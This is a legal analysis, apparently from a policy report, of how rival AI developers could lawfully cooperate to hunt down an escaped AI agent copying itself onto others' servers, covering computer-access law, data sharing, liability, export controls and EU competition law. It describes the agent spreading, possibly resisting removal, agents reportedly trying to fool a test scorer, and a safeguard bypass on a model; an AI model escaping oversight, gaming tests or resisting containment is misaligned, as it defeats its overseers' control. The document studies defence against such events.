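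The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does not cover step 6 either. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice (2024) explain in *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* that a measure falls outside the Act if it gives unauthorised access to someone else's system, even if it does no substantial harm. So B could not rely on the Act even to look inside the clinic's server and confirm that a copy was there.

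### Lawful ways in

The simplest route is to get the owner's consent, which makes the access authorised and can bring the clean-up back within the 2015 Act. How long this takes depends on how quickly the company can find someone able to consent. OpenAI telephoned Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials, but a small business that runs its own server, such as a dental practice, may not answer until after the weekend.

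Liability is a smaller problem in the imagined emergency because most copies of the rogue system run on rented servers. The cloud company owns the hardware, and its terms of service ordinarily let it suspend an account that endangers others. It can freeze the copies without breaking into anyone's computers and keep them for investigators. The AI companies would need another way to stop the copies only on privately owned servers or where a host refuses to act.

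Microsoft has repeatedly gone to civil courts to disable botnets, which are networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. In February 2010 a federal judge in Virginia secretly ordered the company that runs the .com registry to cut off 277 addresses that criminals were using to control a botnet called Waledac. A judge can issue such an order without hearing the other side if a warning would let the defendant escape, and the order normally lasts 14 days. Microsoft sued over another botnet, Rustock, in February 2011, and the seizure of servers at several hosting companies followed about five weeks later. Both cases came after months of investigation.

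Most of these orders apply to registries and hosting companies, not to the infected machines. Microsoft went further in 2013, when its servers sent new settings to computers infected with the Citadel malware so that they could reach antivirus websites again. Some security researchers objected that Microsoft had changed people's computers without their permission. A year later, Microsoft took over addresses belonging to No-IP, a service that criminals were abusing, but Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic. No-IP said that millions of innocent customers' addresses had stopped working, and Microsoft gave up control within days.

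A would have trouble deciding whom to sue. Microsoft sued unnamed criminals, but A's agent has no human operator, a program cannot be a defendant, and the obvious party to blame is A itself. A cloud company could sue A, and A could agree to an order, but the judge would still need a legal basis for binding a host that had done nothing wrong. The most likely basis is the All Writs Act of 1789, which courts have used to issue orders to innocent telephone companies. Trade-secret law also allows emergency seizures, and A's weights are certainly a trade secret, but a judge can order such a seizure only from someone who took the secret improperly, which an unwitting host did not do.

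The government can enter private computers with a warrant. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to plant web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely. Many owners removed them, but hundreds of American servers were still infected when a court authorised the FBI to act. Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* reports that the FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete it. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* reports that the FBI did this without informing the owners or getting their consent. The Justice Department warned owners that they might still have to patch the software and expel the hackers.

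The FBI dates the operation to April 13, 2021, and news of it came roughly six weeks after Microsoft disclosed the flaws, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Operation Remotely Removes Web Shells From Exchange Servers*. Court approval does not need to take that long, because magistrates can approve warrants by telephone, and since 2016 one warrant can cover damaged computers in many parts of the country. Most of the delay probably came from giving owners time to clean up and making sure the command would delete nothing else.

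That second kind of delay would be worse with an escaped agent. A web shell runs commands sent to it, so the FBI only had to send one. A copy of A's agent has its own weights and needs no outside commands, so investigators would have to find another way into each machine and perhaps overcome the agent's attempts to keep them out. In April 2011 a court let the American government take over the control servers of Coreflood, a botnet that stole banking details, and tell the malware to stop running. Officials sought the computer owners' written permission before removing the malware. The same approach would work on A's agent only if its copies took instructions from a shared place, as OpenAI's agents did from their message board.

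| Route | Who can use it | What it reaches | Time in past cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's consent | Anyone | Whatever the owner allows | A telephone call, if somebody answers |
| Suspension by the host | The cloud company | Its own rented servers | No court involved |
| Civil order | A company with a claim | Addresses, hosting accounts, sometimes hardware | About five weeks from lawsuit to seizure for Rustock, after months of preparation |
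| Warrant | The FBI, with private helpers | Private machines in the United States | About six weeks from the disclosure of the flaws in 2021 |

The people who understand the agent work for A, B and C. Federal law lets an officer carrying out a warrant call on others for help, so the companies' engineers could do much of the work while the FBI remained in charge. Officials could save days by drafting a standard warrant application now.

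### Sharing customers' data

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 treats the contents of customers' messages and files differently from records about the customers, such as login times and network addresses. A provider may give the records to any private party, even a competitor, but may give them to the government only with legal process or under an exception. So B could lawfully send A a list of suspicious logins on the first night and still need to check with a lawyer before sending the same list to the FBI.

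The Act's emergency exception covers only disclosure to governments. A provider may give officials both contents and records if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires the disclosure. An agent disrupting a hospital would meet this test, but one occupying servers and copying code might not.

To give contents to A, a provider needs a different exception. The customer can consent, and a customer whose account the agent stole has good reason to. A provider can also disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. This exception would help a cloud company hosting many copies of the agent more than it would help B, if B hosted none and only wanted to help. It is less clear how the Act applies to prompts, because it protects material that a company only stores or processes for a customer, and many AI developers reserve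 the right to read prompts for other purposes.

The 2015 cyber law solves much of this problem. Where it applies, it overrides conflicting federal and state laws, including state privacy laws, and courts must promptly dismiss suits over the sharing. The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice confirm that this protects sharing between private companies. A company loses the protection if it shares personal information it knows to be unrelated to the threat. B could send A the name on an account that the agent was using, but not the whole day's log, which includes thousands of uninvolved customers.

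The Act's overriding power covers only threat indicators and defensive measures, and a rescuer might want to send other things. The power would end if Congress let the Act lapse on December 11. MeriTalk reported that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders on November 1 to keep the House's ten-year extension in the defence bill.

Congress also stated that the 2015 Act does not supersede private contracts or trade-secret rights. A bank that pays for a private version of B's model may have a contract forbidding B to reveal anything about how the bank uses it. B could argue that the Act's bar on lawsuits covers a breach-of-contract claim, and the bank could answer that Congress expressly preserved such contracts. The companies can avoid this dispute by adding a clause to their customer contracts that allows disclosure to other providers during a security emergency.

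Trade secret law creates a risk for each company. If A explains its training method on an open conference call, it may lose legal protection for the method, because the law protects only secrets that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep. If B's next model resembles A's, A may accuse B of using what it heard. A confidentiality agreement drafted before any emergency would deal with A's risk. To reduce its own risk, B should send engineers who don't build its models and keep a list of everyone who saw A's material.

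Companies can also report to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse software flaws that the agent exploited. The clearinghouse discloses them through a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes liability and confidentiality for participating companies as unresolved.

### When the rescue does harm

American law generally does not require anyone to rescue a stranger. B could watch A's agent spread and owe nothing to the agent's victims, as long as B had not contributed to the problem. The 2015 Act creates no duty to act on a warning either. But once B starts helping, it must take reasonable care.

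In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse went out. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse, but that once ships relied on the light, it had to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. By the same logic, if B offered to scan several hosting companies for copies and they stopped scanning for themselves, B could not stop after two days without warning them.

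Courts judge care by the circumstances, and a sudden emergency counts in the rescuer's favour. B would not be liable just because a better engineer with more time would have chosen differently. Many victims would also have no negligence claim, because courts usually refuse to compensate strangers who have lost only money. After the Aliso Canyon gas leak near Los Angeles, the California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses could not recover lost income from the gas company unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. So the clinic with the broken server would have a stronger claim than the patients who missed a day's work. Courts disagree about whether lost data is property damage.

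In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, the security company that later checked OpenAI's findings on the Hugging Face attack, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines put its losses at roughly $500 million, while CrowdStrike argued that their contract capped its liability at a tiny fraction of that. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue claims of gross negligence and computer trespass. The liability caps in B's service contracts might likewise fail against claims of gross negligence, and they don't bind people who never signed those contracts.

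The companies could also be liable for one another's mistakes if a court finds that they formed a joint venture, because members are generally liable for harm that any of them causes in the course of the venture's business. Most courts require a shared financial interest and an equal right of control, so an unpaid rescue that A directs probably isn't a joint venture. The companies should state in writing that they aren't forming one, though a court will look mainly at how they behaved.

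Even without a joint venture, several companies can each be liable for the full damages. If a faulty repair by a pooled team ruined $50 million of hospital equipment, and a California jury put 90 per cent of the blame on company A and 10 per cent on company B, the hospital could collect the whole $50 million from B. Unlike an antitrust defendant, B could then seek A's $45 million share from A, but A might be bankrupt by then.

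B would therefore want A to promise to cover B's losses, except those from B's own reckless or deliberate acts, and to show that it could pay, for example through insurance. A loan agreement should also settle whether B may switch the model off without notice, and who is liable for what the borrowed model does without being told to. After the Hugging Face attack, a lender that had not considered that liability would look careless.

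C could also breach its contracts if it takes computing power from paying customers to give to A. Contract clauses that excuse a company for events beyond its control are unlikely to cover a voluntary decision to help a competitor. Many cloud contracts limit the remedy to a refund or credit, but large buyers of reserved chips often negotiate better terms. C's safest course is to start with the computing power it uses for its own training runs, which it hasn't promised to customers.

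### Can directors help a competitor?

Holland & Knight lists directors' duties among the risks of agreements to slow AI development, and a shareholder might also claim that a rescue breached them. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, courts do not second-guess directors who inform themselves, act in good faith and have no personal stake in the decision. B's directors could easily give a business reason for lending a model, since the agent might reach B's servers next and a disaster at A could bring rules that hurt every developer. Delaware also lets a company do lawful business that its board finds to be in aid of governmental authority, so a written request from officials would help.

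Investments between the companies are a more serious difficulty. If B's directors or its controlling shareholder owned a large part of A, a court might ask whether B was protecting itself or their investment, and would examine the terms of the loan much more closely. B can address this by having directors with no interest in A make the decision and record their reasons.

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Their boards would find it easier to justify a costly rescue than the boards of Google or Meta would.

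A's directors probably run a greater risk than B's. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people, because the board had apparently made no effort to monitor food safety. A frontier developer's board would be in a similar position if it had no system for hearing about escaped agents, or if it refused help in order to protect a product launch.

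### Emergency messages as evidence

If A's head of security writes to B that "our training method probably caused this", A's victims can use the message in court as an admission. B and C will have copies, and plaintiffs can demand those too. The companies can't delete them afterwards, because anyone who expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records. For the same reason, engineers should copy an infected server before wiping it, since it may hold the best evidence of what happened.

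Some legal rules make it safer for a company to fix and disclose problems. A plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so A could fix its method without admitting fault. Under the 2015 Act, giving threat indicators to the federal government does not forfeit attorney-client privilege or trade-secret protection, and regulators generally may not use the indicators to take action against lawful conduct. But the Act protects privilege only for information shared with the government. To keep privilege over what it tells B, A would have to persuade a court that the two share a common legal interest, which may be hard if B might sue A.

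Hiring outside investigators through a law firm does not reliably keep their findings private. After a data breach at Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security company Mandiant. A judge ordered the bank to hand it to the plaintiffs in 2020, partly because the bank had shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators and would have needed one anyway. Companies would have to share a report on an escaped agent at least as widely for it to be useful.

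Congress has dealt with this problem before. Its Year 2000 law relaxed antitrust rules and, with some exceptions, barred plaintiffs from using a company's formal disclosure about its date problems to prove that the disclosure was true. Congress has also kept the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI warnings would do little harm to victims, because they could still prove their case with the companies' ordinary records. It would probably encourage early warnings more than another antitrust exemption would, because an engineer who is unsure whether a model is dangerous has good reason to fear putting a guess in writing.

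### The SAFETY Act and the PREP Act

Congress has twice limited liability for harm done by products meant to protect the public in a catastrophe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies hesitated to sell security technology because one failure could bankrupt them. The SAFETY Act of 2002 lets the Department of Homeland Security approve anti-terrorism products and services, including software, and caps the seller's liability at an amount of insurance the department sets. The PREP Act of 2005 gives makers and users of vaccines, drugs and medical devices almost complete immunity.

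| | SAFETY Act | PREP Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who activates it | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Health and Human Services |
| Trigger | The secretary finds that an act of terrorism has occurred | A declaration of an actual or possible public health emergency |
| What it protects | Technology the department has already approved | Medical countermeasures named in the declaration |
| Effect on claims | Capped at required insurance; no punitive damages | Barred, except for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct |
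| What victims get | Their share of the capped sum | A claim on a federal compensation programme |
| Speed | Months to approve a product | Days, and the declaration can reach back in time |

The SAFETY Act would rarely cover a rogue system. The department would have to have approved the defensive tool beforehand, which rules out a model that B lends in a hurry. The event must also be unlawful and involve methods designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. OpenAI's agents were apparently trying to fool a test scorer, which is hard to call terrorism. Deliberately releasing an agent to shut down power stations might qualify, but the secretary would still have to find that the event was an act of terrorism, and the department has been very reluctant to do so. It made no such finding after the Las Vegas shooting of 2017, although MGM, which owned the hotel the gunman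 fired from, went to court claiming the Act's protection.

The PREP Act suits an emergency much better. In March 2020 the health secretary issued a declaration for COVID-19 that applied from February 4, so it protected companies that had already begun to help. But the Act covers medical products, not software for hunting an escaped agent. If a rogue system helped to release a pathogen, the Act could give the makers of the vaccine legal immunity, but it would not protect the engineers chasing the system.

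A statute for AI could borrow the PREP Act's timing and its exception for wilful misconduct. It should compensate victims more generously, since the federal programme has paid only a small fraction of the claims over COVID-19 products. It should also protect helpers but not A, because protecting A would give it less reason to prevent another escape. Until Congress passes such a statute, the best substitute may be Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law under which the Pentagon and some other agencies can promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually dangerous work. B would first need a government contract to help find the agent, and an official would have to be willing to sign it that night.

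## Would export controls and secrecy rules block the sharing of models, chips or know-how?

Even if an official agreed that night to cover B's losses, B might need a licence before A's foreign engineers could use its model. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which limit what American companies may send abroad or show to foreigners in the United States. In December 2026 these rules would not block most of the sharing in the imagined emergency. But in June the department shut off two AI models worldwide in a single evening, and it could do so again.

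### What counts as an export

The regulations cover goods, software and technology, where "technology" roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Sending any of these out of the country, even by email, is an export. So is releasing technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, because the law treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A Chinese engineer on a work visa counts as a foreign national for this purpose, but one with a green card doesn't. The rules also cover reexports, which are shipments of American items from one foreign country to another.

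Published material falls outside the regulations, so A could post a warning on its website without a licence, though this might alert the agent.

Whether anything else needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will get it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and companies can send most things that aren't on it to most countries without a licence. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which American companies generally may not send even ordinary items without a licence. BIS added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, including the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, according to Lau and colleagues. If copies of A's agent turned up on Megaspeed's servers, A could phone Megaspeed and ask it to close the account, but A would probably need a licence to send it a detection program.

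Within days of adding the Chinese equipment maker Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019, BIS issued a temporary general licence that, among other things, let companies tell Huawei about security flaws in its products. BIS's regulations control some technology for breaking into computers, but since a 2021 revision those particular controls have not applied to exchanges for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Most of what A would share in step 1, such as stolen credentials and network addresses, is not controlled technology.

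An ordinary licence would come too late. The State, Defense and Energy departments can review applications, and the regulations give officials up to 90 days to decide or pass the dispute to the president. Exporters can ask for emergency processing, but they have no right to an answer within hours.

### The control on model weights that nobody enforced

In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced models on the export control list. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the rule covered models with unpublished weights that took at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a scale few models had then reached. Exporters needed a licence for every destination unless an exception applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presume approval for Britain and 17 other allies and partners, and denial for all other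 destinations.

Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) confirms that the decision covered the control on model weights. BIS did not formally delete the entry for that control until November 2026, in an interim rule described in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

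No general rule now applies specifically to model weights. If the 2025 rule had survived, B would at least have known in advance that it needed a licence to send weights to London and would probably get one. Since that rule ended, the government has dealt with advanced models one company at a time.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not tell foreign users from Americans in that time, so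 it disabled both models for every customer.

| Date (2026) | What the Commerce Department did | Which customers could use the models |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Required a licence for access by any foreign national | None |
| June 26 | Exempted listed partners and their foreign staff, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | The listed partners, for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Withdrew the controls on both models | Whomever Anthropic chose, once it restored access |

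The department used an "is informed" letter, a private written notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. It relied on a regulation against diverting technology to foreign military intelligence and on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that such letters, unlike licences, do not require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). This helps to explain how the government could impose a licence requirement faster than it can grant a licence.

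The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Fable's users receive answers but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to Fable with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though people can work back from it to source code with enough effort. The government's best reply is that customers can copy a model by distillation, so access gives away some of the technology. But the regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, and the letter also shut out Canadians and Britons.

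An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified but obeyed it. B's lawyers would presumably advise B to obey such a letter at the start of an emergency, because B would risk criminal penalties by ignoring it and lose only some time by obeying.

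The order followed the kind of warning that step 1 depends on. According to Spencer Fane, Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them. Mayer Brown, citing public reporting, says an American company then took its concerns to senior officials. Kessler would not confirm a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had called the White House, and said the government had made its own assessment. Developers still have reason to conclude that telling a partner or the government about a weakness in a model can get it taken off the market within hours. That risk may do more than the Sherman Act to deter a developer from reporting its own agent's misbehaviour.

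Anthropic's foreign staff could not work on Mythos 5 for two weeks, although they presumably included people who could have helped to fix the problem. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models had also weakened allied countries' cyber capabilities.

Anthropic got the controls lifted by promising to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on standards for future releases. It also trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures, which directly helps a joint defence. But Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back, and the letter set out no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing or appeal.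 According to S&P Global, Kessler warned in July that BIS could also restrict other developers' models if those developers bypassed the voluntary review in the president's June executive order.

Such a letter would disrupt a loan between rivals less than it disrupted a public product. Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its customers, but B would know the name of everyone at A who was using its model, so it could cut off only the foreign nationals. The defence would continue with fewer people, though it might lose some it needed.

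### Renting out chips

American rules have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. In mid-November 2026 it issued an interim rule to close this gap, with publication scheduled for November 19.

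Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (BIS's measure of computing power) to companies based in China, Russia, Iran or another country under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed this limit. The limit also applies to chips already installed abroad if the data centre's owner later starts serving such customers. American-run data centres get no exception, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

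This rule would rarely affect step 3, in which A, B and C pool their compute. It does not apply to data centres inside the United States, and elsewhere it depends on where the customer has its headquarters. Because all three companies are American, they could use capacity in Frankfurt or Tokyo without a licence under this rule.

They could still need a licence if they connect their foreign data centres, because BIS adds together the computing power that "linked" data centres provide to restricted customers. Suppose B has a data centre in Malaysia that rents 200 B200 chips to Chinese companies, and C has one in Singapore that does the same. Each provides 7.2 million units, well under the limit. If B and C joined the two centres to hunt for the agent, BIS could count 14.4 million units, and the companies would need a licence for business that was previously lawful without one. The rule has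 no exception for emergencies. B and C can avoid the problem by pooling only servers in the United States, or by leaving out any foreign site with restricted customers.

The rule would matter much more if a Chinese developer joined the defence and needed to borrow foreign capacity. BIS would consider its licence application case by case, and the rule allows no licence exceptions. The companies could instead give the Chinese developer time on chips in the United States, which the new rule does not cover. They would still need to consider BIS's May 2025 warning about computing services that help Chinese companies train models for weapons or military intelligence. Searching for copies of an escaped agent is very different from training such models, but a cautious compliance officer might disagree.

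WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the interim rule, because BIS itself had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant authority over remote access. Congress has not passed it. Lawmakers from both parties now want to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and their campaign gained strength when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

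The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* summarises the main proposals. Besides the remote access bill, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced chips, and the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over export rules. Lau and colleagues report that a revised Overwatch text would permanently ban Chinese access to the best chips, including over the internet. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing as high as 65 per cent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Chip restrictions can still be dropped late in the negotiations, as a proposal to put American buyers first was from the previous year's defence bill after Huang met Trump, according to The Business Times'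 *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

Chip tracking would do little to find a rogue system, because it shows where a chip is but not what is running on it. The remote access bill could have a larger effect on a joint defence, because it would give the Commerce Department clear authority over cloud access to controlled items. That might make another order like the June 12 one easier to defend in court.

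### Secret intelligence about the agent

American intelligence agencies might know things about an escaped AI agent that the companies do not, for example that copies are running on servers in a country where an agency has secret access. Officials may normally give classified information only to people who hold a security clearance, have signed a secrecy agreement and need to know it. A clearance investigation usually takes months, and foreign nationals are almost never eligible. These rules exclude many of the engineers who would do the work.

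These rules would probably slow the defence more than block it. Most of all, A needs a list of addresses, which an agency can usually declassify without explaining how it got them. The 2015 cyber law requires agencies to have procedures for this. Under a 2009 executive order, an agency head can also disclose classified information to people without clearances when necessary to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. Such disclosure would be easier to justify if the agent were attacking hospitals than if it were occupying servers.

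Secrecy is harder to work around when companies need the reasons as well as the facts. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order before it could respond. The president's executive order of June 2, 2026 could create a similar problem. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", so an engineer without a clearance might not learn why a model was covered.

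Developers can prepare by getting clearances for a few security staff at each company and agreeing on whom an agency should call. But cleared staff cannot freely share what they hear, so they would need an official ready to approve a version for people without clearance.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic, a leading developer, faces an additional obstacle. It had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and forbade contractors to use them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026).

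Two courts have since reached different results. On August 27 a federal judge in California set aside one designation, because the statute behind it requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a purchasing law that applies to "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority accepted that Anthropic may have had good intentions, but held that its motives did not matter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported in mid-November that Anthropic had challenged the ruling. Contractors have to comply with the upheld designation unless that challenge succeeds.

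The designation does not ban all work with Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling doesn't bar the company's products from the rest of the federal government. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all Pentagon contractors, could use an Anthropic model to hunt for an escaped agent on their commercial servers, but not on the servers they run for the Pentagon. There they would need a different tool, perhaps a weaker one.

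It is less clear whether a contractor could install a repair on a Pentagon system if Claude wrote it for the contractor's commercial software. A cautious lawyer would probably advise against it until the Pentagon consented in writing. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises contractors to identify even indirect uses of Anthropic's technology, which implies they should record any borrowed model and what it produced.

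The ruling could also affect a joint refusal or halt. On that article's reading, the purchasing law applies when a supplier might deny, disrupt or limit a function the government considers necessary, even if the supplier means no harm. Developers that agreed to switch off a risky model would be doing this to any military office that relied on it. Hegseth would still have to find that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but in Anthropic's case the court upheld that finding too. A developer with large Pentagon contracts would want to consult officials before joining a halt.

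### Lending a model to a team in London

Suppose B, in California, agrees to lend A an unreleased model. A is also American, but its best investigators are 20 people in London, none of them an American citizen or permanent resident. Seventeen are British and three are Chinese citizens, one of whom has permanent residence in Britain. B's lawyers would have to work through these questions:

1. Does B keep the weights? If London sends requests to a model in California, BIS's older opinions suggest that B exports nothing. If B sends the weights to London, it plainly makes an export to Britain, and the object code comparison would not help it. B has commercial reasons to keep the weights anyway. It should also brief its engineers, because explaining over a video call how the model was built can itself be an export of technology.

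2. Is the model, or anything B would explain about it, on the control list? BIS no longer controls weights as such, so probably not. An exception could arise if B had adapted the model for military use, because the State Department's stricter rules on arms might then apply. B can ask BIS for an official classification before any emergency, and the regulations call for an answer within 14 days, though it may take longer for something this new.

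3. Who counts as Chinese? If the technology is uncontrolled, nationality makes no difference at this stage. If B's explanations do include controlled technology, its release to a Chinese citizen in London may count as a reexport to China. The engineer with permanent residence in Britain would normally count as British, which leaves two people who might need a licence. A can draw up this roster now and have other staff ready to cover the controlled parts. It should restrict only those parts, because British law prohibits discrimination at work on grounds of nationality.

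4. Does B know of a forbidden user or purpose? Neither A nor its British subsidiary is on the Entity List, and a Chinese passport does not make someone an agent of Chinese military intelligence. But BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so B could not ignore real warning signs. A can screen the team beforehand and give B a written record of the result.

5. Where does the work run? If the team needs chips in Britain, the November rule does not stand in the way, because A has its headquarters in the United States. The passports of the people at the keyboards are irrelevant to that rule.

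6. Has the Commerce Department sent B a letter? If it resembled the June 12 letter, B would have to disconnect all 20 people, the British as well as the Chinese, however well it had answered the other questions.

7. Does the work depend on American intelligence? B could not pass classified material to London. The usual route is from one government to the other, and A can arrange in advance for someone in London with a British clearance to receive it.

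If B were Anthropic, A would also have to keep the borrowed model away from its Pentagon work.

B can settle most of this in a few weeks of quiet preparation, but it cannot rule out a letter. The most useful precedent is Lutnick's partial exemption of June 26. As quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, it removed the licence requirement for the companies on an attached list "and their foreign national employees", so officials did not have to vet each engineer. The department could write a similar exemption now for emergency loans among named developers. Ordinary export licences last four years, so one application could cover several models. The conditions might be that the weights stay in the United States, the lender logs every request and access ends with the emergency. Officials would probably exclude the two Chinese engineers, at least at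 first, leaving A with 18 of its 20 investigators.

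## Would an American exemption protect cooperation with companies in Europe, Britain or China?

Even if Congress passed the Schiff-Banks bill and the Commerce Department approved a loan to London, competition authorities abroad could still act against the companies. Each authority applies its own law to conduct that affects its own market. If A, B and C agree in California to hold back a model, customers in Paris and Manchester also have to wait for it. The European Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) could then investigate, even if American law permitted the agreement.

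An American exemption did not shield exporters from European competition law in the 1980s. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 exempts export associations from American antitrust law. In 1984 the European Commission found that wood pulp producers, including American members of such an association, had coordinated their prices in Europe. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in 1988 that European law applied because the producers had carried out their agreement in Europe. It saw no conflict with the American statute, which allowed companies to form such associations but did not require them to. The Court later threw out most of the price findings for lack of proof, but its ruling on jurisdiction stands.

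The Schiff-Banks bill has the same weakness, because it would permit a joint halt without ordering one. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, so a developer with $40 billion in sales could owe $4 billion. Customers can also sue in national courts, but can recover only their actual loss plus interest.

### Article 101 and its exception

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include agreements to "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", which describes a joint halt quite well. If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, the Commission doesn't have to prove any effect on competition.

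So far this resembles the American per se rule. But European law lets companies defend any agreement, even one of that kind, under the third paragraph of Article 101. They have to prove all four of these conditions:

1. The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction is indispensable to achieving the benefit.
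4. The companies cannot eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

| Condition | Step 1: exchange warning signs | Step 3: pool compute | Step 5: jointly halt training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Defenders find copies sooner | Defenders search logs and repair flaws sooner | Lower risk of another escape |
| Consumers' share | Safer accounts | A few days' lost capacity, in return for clean servers | A longer wait for better models, in return for a benefit spread over the whole public |
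| Indispensable | Yes, if limited to technical data and matching accounts | Yes, if limited to the chips needed | Only for a suspect method, until the companies find the fault |
| Competition remains | Yes | Yes | Doubtful if every leading developer joins |
| Likely result | Lawful, usually without needing the exception | Probably lawful | Arguable for a short halt, unlikely for a general slowdown |

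Warnings rarely need the exception because they don't restrict competition. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires member states to let companies exchange technical warnings voluntarily. Unlike the American law of 2015, it gives companies no antitrust exemption. European data protection law lets companies process personal data for network security, provided they use only what they strictly need.

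A joint halt is harder to justify. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled on a plan by Irish beef processors to shrink their industry by having the companies that stayed pay others to close. The processors said overcapacity had put the industry in crisis. The Court held that the plan had the object of restricting competition, whatever its motive, but left open whether it could meet the four conditions.

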